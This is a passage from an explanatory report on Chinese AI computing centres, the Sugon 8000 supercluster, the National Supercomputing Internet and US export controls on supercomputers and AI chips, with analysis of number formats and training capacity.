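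The original Ascend 910, now called the 910A, was still in use for research in 2025. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, because neither chip supports BF16. The team, from Tsinghua University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, trained a two-billion-parameter model and published its weights, data and code. The model outperformed other fully open models of similar size.

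FP16's narrow range caused the team much the same trouble as it had BaGuaLu's developers. In an earlier version of the network, the largest activations passed 10,000 after a trillion tokens, and lowering the loss factor to prevent overflow turned many small gradients into zeros. Chips with BF16 largely avoid this problem. The team rescaled the values before and after each part of a layer and put a soft limit on the final output scores. With a soft limit of 30, for example, a score of 10 becomes 9.6 and a score of 100 becomes 29.9.

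Cloud Brain III took longer than planned. In November 2023 Gao announced a machine with Huawei's newer Ascend 910C and up to 16,000 petaflops, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). The laboratory expected to present it by early 2025. Cailianshe's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) reports that it took first place in June 2026 on IO500, a ranking of storage systems. The first 10,000 petaflops entered trial operation only in October 2026, while construction continued, according to Ruisi's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026).

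The state treats the machine as national scientific infrastructure, a status it also gives to telescopes and particle accelerators. In July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first-class National Science and Technology Progress Award, as Lu Shaocong (2026) reported in *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖*.

### Centres in other cities

In April 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, included AI computing centres in its definition of "new infrastructure", which encouraged cities to invest in them. Wuhan opened a centre with 100 petaflops in May 2021, and Xi'an opened one with 300 petaflops that September. Both used Huawei's Ascend chips. At 256 teraflops per chip, the centres would have needed about 390 and 1,170 chips respectively, far fewer than Cloud Brain II had.

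Local governments and the companies they own usually pay for such centres, and the supplier often helps to run them. Universities, research institutes and local companies can apply for computing time. Some centres subsidise it. Sixth Tone reported that one in Zhengzhou gave local technology companies free computing vouchers.

National guidance encouraged building centres and using Chinese chips. In a 2023 guide, the State Information Centre, a government research body, estimated that investment in a centre could lead to about three times as much growth in the core AI industry, assuming 80% of the centre's capacity was in use. The same year, the Ministry of Science and Technology set conditions for public computing platforms seeking national recognition. If a platform mixed Chinese and foreign chips, Chinese ones were to provide at least 60% of its rated capacity.

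Later that year, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) with other agencies, set yearly targets up to 2025. The national target for 2025 was 300 exaflops. The plan called for more supercomputing as well as more AI computing, so the new centres supplemented the old ones.

### Why the petaflops figures are not comparable

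AI computing centres usually state their capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the TOP500 list uses FP64. The national target of 300 exaflops is in FP32, according to Hanso. A conversion would need a fixed ratio between the formats, but the ratio depends on the chip:

| Processor | FP64 peak | 16-bit peak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro (new Sunway machine) | 14.0 teraflops | 55.3 teraflops | 4 |
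| LX2 (LineShine) | 60.3 teraflops | 241 teraflops | 4 |
| CNIS accelerator | about 33 teraflops | 470 teraflops | 14 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 19.5 teraflops | 312 teraflops | 16 |
| Ascend 910A | FP64 steps run on the host CPU | 256 teraflops | none |

LineShine's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 10.9 exaflops, more than ten times Cloud Brain II's 1,000 petaflops. The 2,198 petaflops that LineShine sustained on HPL can't be compared directly with Cloud Brain II's rating, because HPL measures FP64 performance. The completed Cloud Brain III would be faster than LineShine at 16 bits, with 16 exaflops, assuming its rating is also in a 16-bit format. It would still be a poor replacement for LineShine in simulations that need FP64.

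The Ascend chip's design explains why its speed differs so much between number formats. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds of arithmetic unit. The Cube unit multiplies small blocks of matrices very quickly but, on the 910A, accepts only short number formats. The Vector unit handles most other work and reaches 2 teraflops in FP32. Cloud Brain II's 4,096 chips therefore have a combined FP32 peak of about 8 petaflops, less than a hundredth of their 16-bit peak.

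Xue and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by splitting each FP32 number into a large and a small FP16 part, much like the 8-bit method proposed for GPUs. In decimals, the same method turns 1.234 × 5.678 into (1.2 + 0.034) × (5.6 + 0.078). The three largest products are 6.72, 0.0936 and 0.1904, which add up to 7.004, close to the exact 7.0067. The method omits the fourth product because it is so small. On the 910A, this gave matrix products with nearly FP32 accuracy at about 60 teraflops, 30 times the Vector unit's peak. The FP32 rating of an Ascend cluster thus depends on which operations it performs and how the code is written.

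Official announcements often don't make these distinctions. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025) describes an AI centre as a set of supercomputers capable of exascale calculations, without giving a number format. The city's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) equates 10,000 petaflops with five million notebook computers, or 2 teraflops per notebook.

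Manufacturers have since moved to even shorter number formats. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang Jie, 2026) reports that Huawei rates its 1,024-card Ascend 950 system at one exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and two in 4-bit. A centre that switched to such ratings could double its published capacity without adding chips.

### Hardware, software and customers

The two kinds of centre also suit different programs. Xue and colleagues measured 324 teraflops, or 86% of peak, on one of the 910C's two dies when it multiplied FP16 matrices. When it multiplied an FP32 matrix by a vector, it reached at most 1.5 teraflops, because memory could not supply data fast enough. Simulations do much more matrix-vector multiplication than language models do.

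Some scientific programs still run well on Ascend chips after extensive changes. The team's simulation of a 30-qubit quantum computer took 11.4 seconds on a 910C, compared with 14.3 seconds on an NVIDIA A800 using NVIDIA's own software. Keeping data on the Ascend chip for several operations in a row halved the simulation's time there. For HPL-MxP, the team ran the large matrix products on the Ascend chips and left the steps that need FP64 to ordinary CPUs.

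Ascend's AI software is more complete than Sunway's, but it was far from mature in the early years. *CodeGeeX* (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter code-writing model on 1,536 Ascend 910 chips. Combining small operations and tuning MindSpore raised the training speed from 24.2 to 54.3 billion tokens a day, which is still an MFU of only about 12%. At the higher speed, processing the model's 850 billion tokens would have taken 16 days, but the training took two months, so the cluster must have been slower or idle for much of that time.

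Peng Cheng Laboratory also had to persuade its own researchers to use Cloud Brain II. A page on OpenI, its open-source platform, announces the second round of a staff contest meant to encourage use of the machine and train skilled users. A project on the same site ports Meta's Llama model from PyTorch to MindSpore so that researchers can use it on Ascend chips.

Supercomputing centres serve a broader range of sciences than AI centres, which mainly serve people who train or run AI models. By 2023, Sunway TaihuLight had supported more than 1,000 projects in over 20 fields, including aerospace, weather, medicine and manufacturing (Yang Jie, 2023, *织密算网 超算接入“寻常百姓家”可期*). The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation used the Wuhan AI centre for Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and speech, and Xidian University used the Xi'an AI centre for a model that analyses satellite images.

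State-owned companies have their own, larger Ascend clusters. China Telecom's developers trained an early version of their language model TeleChat on 640 NVIDIA A100s. They then moved to the company's data centre in Shanghai, where they used up to 8,000 Ascend chips, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

Private companies now carry out the largest training runs on Chinese chips. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

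### Idle capacity

From 2023, Chinese media reported that many AI centres had too few customers. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites a Chinese trade publication that found idle servers and some closures. Developers had overestimated demand, and many operators lacked the skills to run complex AI work.

Up to 80% of newly built capacity was unused, according to a 2025 article in MIT Technology Review that relied on local reports. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* and TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeat the figure from that article, so they do not confirm it independently. According to EMARKETER, local governments, state-backed companies and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating. The 80% is an upper estimate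 for this mixed group, and there is no separate figure for public centres.

Another widely quoted figure has less to do with AI because it measures the use of CPUs, not accelerators. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a State Information Centre report that put CPU use on privately held servers below 5%. The report was about public cloud services, so there was reason to stress how poorly companies use their own servers.

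"Unused" can also mean different things. One centre may have cards that nobody rents, while another may rent out all its cards to customers who leave them idle between jobs. Even a busy card may spend most of its time waiting for data, so a low MFU, like CodeGeeX's, does not mean that a centre lacks customers.

One likely cause is the small size of many centres. With the 100 petaflops it had when it opened, the Wuhan centre would need more than two and a half years to train DeepSeek-V3 at an MFU of 40%. That capacity is equivalent to about 390 Ascend 910s, which together have 12.5 terabytes of memory, barely more than the 10.7 terabytes required for the model's weights, gradients and optimizer state. Such a centre can train smaller models or adapt existing ones, but developers of leading models have to train them elsewhere.

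Mixing different types of chips makes training even harder. Faster chips have to wait for slower ones at every step, and each type needs its own operators and communication software. A training team therefore usually has to treat a site with 1,000 cards from three manufacturers as three small clusters. The rule favouring Chinese chips in mixed platforms supported domestic manufacturers but did not make their products work together.

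Demand also shifted from training models to running them. Training can happen far from users, so it made sense to build in remote regions with cheap electricity. But a chatbot has to answer within seconds, so its operator prefers sites near customers or large network hubs. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* argues that electricity is rarely the constraint. Data centres use only 1.68% of China's supply, and plentiful power does not make badly placed or poorly managed chips useful.

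### Official and industry replies

The government responded by tightening approval and trying to share existing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes new requirements such as minimum utilisation and signed purchase contracts. The industry ministry also worked with the three state telecom companies on a platform to sell unused computing time from many centres.

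A more optimistic article in Sixth Tone compares the idle centres to optical cable laid during the dot-com boom that became useful years later. Operators can refit the centres, and companies in poorer western regions can rent computing power cheaply. The comparison is imperfect because unused cable keeps most of its value for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years.

By 2026, companies were complaining about a shortage of computing power. Dong Longfei of the chipmaker Moore Threads told Yang Jie that demand exceeded supply, and compared computing to cement during a railway boom. In July, Li Bin of Sugon, which also sells computing equipment, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that the investment was not a bubble, at least so far, because AI agents had greatly increased demand.

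Tencent's account is more convincing because the company buys chips. Its cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told the China Securities Journal (2026) in June that the company did not have enough computing power and had to make better use of what it had. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target mainly because the company could not buy enough GPUs.

Tencent can face a shortage while centres elsewhere sit empty, because a company that needs thousands of fast, identical chips near its users gains little from a few hundred old Ascend cards in a distant city. New state projects are therefore larger. Shenzhen completed a cluster of 10,000 Chinese AI cards in March 2026, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026) notes that the government's work report for the year lists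 very large AI clusters among its main tasks.

Faster links could make scattered centres more useful. Fang Lei of the computing provider Jiuzhang said in the same China Securities Journal coverage that companies could now combine computing power from different regions because yearly rents had fallen to 200,000 or 300,000 yuan, from what might once have been more than a million.

Linking distant computing centres works better for serving models than for training one large model across them. DeepSeek-V3's gradients take up 1.3 terabytes in BF16. Two centres would need almost two minutes to combine them over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, while DeepSeek's cluster completed a training step in 20 seconds. Training across distant sites therefore requires methods that exchange much less data.

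A national market for computing power is also years away. According to Webull (2026), Gao Wen said at a July 2026 conference that a live database for the National Data Administration already covered 70% of the country's computing resources. The database can show the operating status of each centre, so it could provide much better evidence on idle capacity than press reports. Gao expected the next stage, shared computing for selected groups of users, to take about five years. Opening the network to the public might take ten or twenty years.

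## The Zhengzhou supercluster: supercomputing and AI in one state system

The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou is a single machine meant to do the work of both a supercomputing centre and an AI computing centre. Its manufacturer, Sugon, announced on 10 July 2026 that the machine had entered use, Mao and Liang (2026) report in *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成*. Sugon has been on the US Entity List since 2019. Some English-language articles call the machine the Dawning 8000, including Alwihda Info's *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026). Most public information about it comes from Sugon and Chinese state media.

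### The cards and the network

Some computing centres have separate partitions for simulation and AI. Chen's *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (2026) reports that the Sugon 8000 does away with this division. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, said in People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026) that each chip has to handle both engineering simulations and neural networks. The system supports number formats from 64 bits down to 8 bits or fewer.

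The accelerator is Hygon's BW1000, one of the GPU-like chips that the company calls DCUs (deep computing units). Press reports, such as Chik's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*, sometimes name Sugon as the maker. Hygon also makes CPUs that run software written for Intel's and AMD's x86 chips. According to Li Wenyao (2026), the company offers CPUs and DCUs as a pair, with the CPU running existing industrial software and the DCU doing the heavy arithmetic.

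Sugon's announcements do not give the speed of a single card, but two other sources suggest similar figures. CNIS, the GPU machine that trained MatRIS-MoE, is probably the Sugon 8000, and its accelerators peak at 32.7 teraflops in FP64 and 470 teraflops at 16 bits. Li Wenyao (2025) reports in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* that Sugon's building block for large clusters has 16 racks of 640 cards, or 10,240 cards, and a peak of just over 5 exaflops. That is about 490 teraflops per card. The article does not state the number format, but the match with CNIS suggests 16 bits.

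At the CNIS figures, 100,000 cards would peak at 3.3 exaflops in FP64 and 47 exaflops at 16 bits. LineShine's peaks are 2.7 and 10.9 exaflops. The Sugon 8000 would therefore, in theory, be slightly faster for simulation and more than four times as fast for AI. The card's ratio of 16-bit to FP64 speed is close to that of NVIDIA's A100, so Sugon's combination of supercomputing and AI in one chip resembles what NVIDIA was already selling in 2020.

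The network, scaleFabric, lets one node read and write another's memory directly, without involving the other node's processor. Sugon told the China Securities Journal that a message takes as little as 0.9 microseconds from end to end and that one network can connect more than 110,000 cards. The best evidence from outside the company is the MatRIS-MoE paper, which reports 93.8% weak scaling efficiency for its largest model, trained on all 45,056 accelerators of CNIS.

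Some programs scale less well. Researchers at the Zhengzhou supercomputing centre adapted FBPIC, which simulates particle accelerators, for Hygon's cards. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend* reports that four cards did only 2.72 times as much work as one, an efficiency of 68%. The main limits were communication between nodes and waiting for other processes.

Porting FBPIC to Hygon's cards took substantial programming, but much less than the 60,000 lines of operator code that BaGuaLu needed. The cards use HIP, a programming system that closely resembles NVIDIA's CUDA. FBPIC is written in Python and relied on a compiler whose support for HIP-type hardware is no longer maintained, so the team rewrote the most demanding parts in C/C++. Most of the new code runs on both NVIDIA GPUs and DCUs. The team then adjusted how many threads work together in each routine, which cut the time per simulation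 step from 149 to 113 milliseconds.

Cooling a machine this dense is difficult. The computing equipment sits in a fluorinated liquid that boils at about 50°C. The hardware runs at 80 to 90°C, so it boils the liquid, and the vapour carries the heat to a condenser, turns back into liquid and flows back. Sugon says cooling and other overheads add only 4% to the power the computers themselves use.

### How many cards there are

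Reports from 2026 show the site growing quickly, but the wording changes in July:

| Date | Cards | Description |
|---|---|---|
| February | more than 30,000 | in trial operation |
| April | 60,000 | in operation |
| July | more than 100,000 | the site is "capable of providing" them |
| October | more than 100,000 | the system is "capable of supporting" them |

The July wording comes from *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (Global Times, 2026), and the October wording comes from *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026). The limit of 110,000 cards depends on the network, so a system can support 100,000 cards without containing that many.

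Other reports treat the cards as installed. Chen describes the machine as a "true" 100,000-card system, and People's Daily describes it as completed. The pace is also plausible, because the site added about 30,000 cards between early February and mid-April, and adding another 40,000 by July would have required only slightly faster deliveries. Each of Sugon's building blocks contains 10,240 cards, so three, six and ten blocks would contain 30,720, 61,440 and 102,400 cards, which fits all the published totals. The site therefore probably had about 100,000 cards by July, but none of these reports gives an exact count or mentions an outside inspection.

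### The National Supercomputing Internet

The Sugon 8000 is the largest machine on the National Supercomputing Internet. This platform, which government ministries initiated, opened in April 2024 and is mainly a marketplace for computing time and software from many centres. In Yang Xue's *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁* (2026), Cao Zhennan of the National Research Center for High-Performance Computer Engineering Technology compares it to the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. By the end of 2025, the platform offered more than 7,200 products and had run 196 million jobs.

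People's Daily reported in July 2026 that the platform had more than 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 accelerator cards in total, and over 1.4 million users. If the Zhengzhou machine has 100,000 cards and the total includes them, it has two fifths of the platform's cards.

The platform's starter package for new users contains 200 card-hours of computing, 10 million tokens of language model use and 500 gigabytes of storage. If the cards are BW1000s and reach an MFU of 40%, 200 card-hours are about enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. That is useful for a student project or a test, but training DeepSeek-V3 would take almost 25,000 such packages.

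Users without programming experience can also describe a calculation in ordinary language. A Sugon subsidiary has built AI agents that set up the work for more than 100 common scientific tasks.

The core node in Zhengzhou, which opened officially on 8 July 2026, schedules resources and matches suppliers with customers across the wider network, and is also the network's largest supplier. Yang Xue presents it as a remedy for the idle capacity at other centres, which she attributes to poor matching of supply and demand and to incompatible hardware and software. A marketplace can help with matching but does less about incompatibility, because a program written for Huawei's Ascend chips still needs new code to run on Hygon's. A very large pool of identical cards might even draw customers away from small centres.

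Cao also said that the core node's computing power equalled a fifth to a quarter of China's total for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the known figures. The national target for 2025 was 300 exaflops in FP32, and 100,000 cards with the CNIS specifications have an FP32 peak of 6.6 exaflops, about 2% of the target. Their 16-bit peak would be 16% of the target, which is closer to Cao's figure, but this compares 16-bit performance with an FP32 target.

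### Why a national pool is not a training cluster

The platform can send a job to any centre with free capacity. This works well when jobs are independent. A chemist who wants to test 1,000 molecules can run 500 in Zhengzhou and 500 in Shenzhen, because neither half needs results from the other. Training one model is different, since all the chips have to exchange data at every step.

A signal takes almost 7 milliseconds to travel the 1,350 kilometres or so between Zhengzhou and Shenzhen, because light in optical fibre covers 200,000 kilometres per second. That is about 7,500 times as long as the 0.9 microseconds that Sugon gives for its own network. In a model with 60 MoE layers, the four all-to-alls per layer add up to 240 exchanges per batch. If each had to wait for data from the other city, the delays would total 1.6 seconds per batch, even over a line with unlimited capacity.

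Network capacity is the bigger problem, as the earlier example of combining DeepSeek-V3's gradients over a 100-gigabit line showed. According to figures from Zhou and colleagues, a single CNIS node can send 16 times as much data as such a line can carry. Pooling 250,000 cards lets the platform run many separate jobs, but the largest model it can train efficiently still depends on its largest single cluster.

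The early workload in Zhengzhou also consisted mostly of small jobs. According to People's Daily, the machine ran at full load in its first week and processed an average of more than 150,000 jobs a day. If all 100,000 cards were busy all day, they supplied 2.4 million card-hours, or an average of at most 16 per job, equivalent to one card running for 16 hours or 16 cards for an hour. A few very large jobs may have run among them, but full use of the machine is not enough to show that anyone was training a large model.

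### Forecasts and simulations

Weather forecasting is the best-described use of the machine so far. In September 2026, Sugon and a centre of the China Meteorological Administration announced that a Chinese model called MCV had calculated a ten-day global forecast in under an hour (Xinhua, *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour*, 2026). The model divides the atmosphere into cells about five kilometres wide, fine enough to show the spiral structure of a typhoon.

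The Earth's surface has about 20 million cells of that size. With cells one kilometre wide there would be 25 times as many, and the model would need about five times as many time steps because weather crosses a smaller cell sooner. The same forecast would then take 125 times as much arithmetic, or about five days at the same speed, so forecasters still need much faster machines to reach the kilometre scale.

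MCV is a traditional simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system trains AI models. The meteorological centre's part in the announcement makes the figure more credible than one from Sugon alone. However, Xinhua gives neither the number of cards nor the accuracy of the forecast, so the figure is hard to compare with results from other systems.

Chen lists other large calculations on the machine, including protein folding and simulations of water with about a trillion atoms and turbulence with 100 trillion grid cells. A turbulence simulation of that size is possible but would require most of the machine. With 64 GB each, 100,000 cards have 6.4 petabytes of memory, or 64 bytes per cell. That is enough for eight FP64 numbers, and a flow simulation needs at least four for the velocity and pressure.

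By July, more than 70 programs had run on 10,000 cards. Wang and Ma report that more than 20 had run on the full system by October, when Sugon presented ten research projects in fields from crop breeding to commercial spaceflight. These numbers come from the company. The evidence is better for the chemistry program that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, because its developers described their methods and measurements in a paper that the prize committee assessed.

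Press coverage also cites the system's IO500 storage ranking. In June 2026, Sugon's ParaStor storage took first place in both the full-size and ten-node lists for systems in regular use. IO500 is an outside benchmark, but it measures how fast a machine reads and writes files, not how fast it calculates. Peng Cheng Laboratory also claimed first place that month for its Cloud Brain III, presumably in a different list.

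### Running 500 models and training one

Xinhua writes that the Sugon 8000 supports more than 500 "mainstream large models". This probably means it can run them after someone else has trained them. In July, Li Bin told the China Securities Journal that the machine offered more than 400 such models for online use. He estimated it could handle 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. Running a trained model usually takes far fewer cards than training it, so the number of supported models is weak evidence of the machine's ability to train one.

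Li also said that leading Chinese AI companies had completed full pretraining runs on about 10,000 of the machine's cards, for their latest language, "semantic" and world models. A world model predicts how an environment will change. He did not name the companies or give model sizes, the amount of data or the length of the runs. Outsiders cannot check the claim without a named model, but it is plausible, since 10,000 cards at an MFU of 40% could train DeepSeek-V3 in about 20 days, and Sugon had started a joint programme with model developers in Zhengzhou in February.

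Li said that no large model could yet use 100,000 cards. He mentioned engineering problems and said that using that many would hardly improve a model's performance. The work would be hard to divide because, as on the new Sunway machine, a batch the size of DeepSeek's would give each processor only about 600 tokens per step, and the cards would spend much more of their time exchanging data. Failures would also be frequent, as on any machine with this many parts.

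If CNIS is the Sugon 8000, the most detailed evidence of large-scale training on the machine is still the hour-long speed test of MatRIS-MoE.

*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator that its developers trained on 224 Hygon K100 AI cards, four to a node. Combining gradients across the 56 nodes took a lot of time, so the team used a fast network and calculated reusable data in advance, such as the numerical form of the image captions. JuZhou shows that developers can train a complete image model on Hygon hardware, but its cluster had less than 0.25% of the cards reported for Zhengzhou.

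Sugon and a Beijing institute for AI in science have started work on a second 100,000-card system. Li said the next step for large language models was to work with developers on algorithms that can use so many cards.

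## US export rules on Chinese supercomputers and the supply of their chips

Most of the organisations that built or run the supercomputers described so far are on the US Entity List, and the US government usually refuses licences to sell to them. This makes it very hard for the centres to buy American processors, but it doesn't stop China from designing its own. When a machine uses Chinese-designed chips, the main things the United States can restrict are the factory equipment, design software and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needed to make them.

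The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. Its authority covers American goods anywhere in the world, foreign goods with more than a certain share of American content, and some foreign goods made with American technology. The last group matters a great deal for supercomputers because Asian factories make most of the world's advanced chips with American equipment and software.

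### Who is on the Entity List

A committee with members from several US government departments decides who goes on the list. A majority is enough to add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. The committee added most of China's supercomputing organisations in three rounds:

| Date | Organisations | Stated grounds | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); the national centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American parts; both machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | reviewed case by case |
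| June 2019 | Sugon, Higon, two Haiguang chip companies, Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | military customers, military ownership, or ownership ties to Sugon | presumption of denial |
| April 2021 | the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip designers | buying American items for activities that support China's military or weapons programmes | presumption of denial |

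The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) targeted specific machines, including Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors and led the TOP500 at the time. The notice does not give the evidence for the nuclear claim.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers. The Jiangnan Institute, which develops the Sunway machines, belongs to a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers. The rule added the Hygon group's chip companies to the list because Sugon owned stakes in them. Hygon accelerators are now used in the Sugon 8000.

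According to the same notice, NUDT got around the rules after 2015 by buying goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University" and using four addresses that were not in its listing. The Bureau added the alias and the addresses to the listing and changed NUDT's licence policy to a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives much vaguer grounds. It states in one sentence that all seven organisations support China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes, so it is unclear which of these applies to the Shenzhen centre, for example. The three chip designers are Phytium and two companies connected with Sunway: Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center.

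Dongarra names LineShine's builders as the Shenzhen centre and Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co. Ltd. The 2021 notice gives "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as another name for the national centre, so the builders were on the list before work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023. The three notices cover seven national centres but not the one in Kunshan.

### The supercomputer rule of October 2022

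The Entity List applies to particular buyers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added a rule that applies to any supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in FP64 or 200 petaflops in FP32, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (1,178 cubic metres) or less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still used this definition in August 2026. The definition's notes give the example of racks 6.5 feet high on 6,400 square feet of floor, which is exactly 41,600 cubic feet. The space can include the gaps between racks and extend over several floors.

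LineShine easily meets the definition. Its FP64 peak of 2.7 exaflops is 27 times the performance threshold. Dongarra gives its floor area as 333 square metres, or about 3,580 square feet, but no cabinet height. With cabinets 6.5 feet high, the machine would take up about 23,300 cubic feet, just over half the volume limit. It would exceed the limit only if the cabinets were taller than about 11.6 feet.

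The result holds even if Dongarra's floor area leaves out the aisles. Each cabinet has an FP64 peak of 30.9 petaflops, so just four of the machine's roughly 90 cabinets have a combined peak above 100 petaflops.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a covered item will be used to develop, build, operate, maintain or repair a Chinese supercomputer, or to make a component for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers many ordinary chips and computer parts as well as powerful ones. The usual exception for replacement parts does not apply, so an American company that repairs servers could not send a spare processor without a licence. The Bureau reviews applications from Chinese users with a presumption of denial. In 2022 it expected the rule to add five licence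 applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on AI chips.

The 2022 rule also covers many foreign-made chips. Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses American equipment to make a processor designed in China. Two separate provisions can require an American licence:

- One applies if the buyer, or another party to the deal, is among 28 Chinese organisations that the Bureau marked on the Entity List. All 16 organisations in the table above are among them, along with AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek.
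- The other applies if the manufacturer knows that the processor is for a supercomputer in China, even if nobody involved is on the Entity List.

The Bureau explained that ordinary export controls would be ineffective because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States. A Chinese centre could no longer avoid the restrictions by designing its own chip and ordering it from a foreign factory.

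### The separate thresholds for AI chips

The rules for AI chips depend on the speed of each chip rather than that of the whole machine. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format used. NVIDIA's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

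In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H800 fell outside this rule because its links were slower. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by removing the condition on links, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also restricted chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. This density test makes it harder to avoid the limit by selling several small chips instead of one large one. A lower tier covers some slower or less dense chips.

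These are the results for the main processors in this field, based on the peak speeds given earlier. The last column shows how many of each it takes to reach the supercomputer threshold.

| Processor | TPP | Number needed for a "supercomputer" |
|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro (new Sunway machine) | about 900 | 7,100 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 3,860, or 7,680 in 8-bit arithmetic | 1,700 |
| CNIS accelerator | 7,520 | 3,100 |
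| NVIDIA A100 | 4,992 | 5,100 |
| Ascend 910A (Cloud Brain II) | 4,096 | 100,000 |

The SW26010-Pro is below every AI chip threshold, but the 96,000 nodes that BaGuaLu used had a combined FP64 peak 13 times the supercomputer threshold. A control based only on AI chips would therefore not have covered the machine.

Conversely, Cloud Brain II's Ascend chips are fast enough to fall under the AI chip controls. The machine was used to train PanGu-α, but its chips' combined FP32 peak of about 8 petaflops is far below the 200 petaflops in the supercomputer definition. The definition suits machines for simulation and can exclude machines that only do AI.

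The LX2 has a TPP of 3,860 in FP64, FP32 and 16-bit formats, because its speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Dongarra's figure for 8-bit integers is higher and would put its TPP above 4,800. Even at 3,860, the chip would probably fall into the lower tier, which starts at 1.6 TPP per square millimetre for a chip of this speed. Standard lithography machines cannot print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres, and even two compute dies of that size would have a density of 2.2.

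In practice, a Chinese company that designs, makes and uses its own chip does not have to keep it below these limits. They matter when the company needs a foreign factory or wants to buy a foreign chip.

### Changes up to December 2026

Since 2023 the Bureau has tightened the controls on chip supply while easing or suspending others.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The restriction also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a subsidiary in another country cannot buy HBM freely for its parent. In January 2025 the Bureau turned to foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the foundry can show otherwise, for example by the number of transistors the chip contains.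 The presumption applies to chips made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order a powerful chip through an intermediary that describes it as something harmless.

The largest easing was for finished AI chips. In January 2026 the Bureau started reviewing applications case by case for chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200, instead of presuming denial. This helps the national supercomputing centres little, because they still face a presumption of denial under the Entity List.

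The Bureau of Industry and Security has also suspended its "Affiliates Rule" of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The suspension began in November 2025 and was to last a year, but the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. Until then, the Bureau has to list subsidiaries by name, as it did with Higon in 2019. A new subsidiary of a company like Sugon can therefore buy some goods that its parent cannot, though the rules on supercomputers and AI chips still apply.

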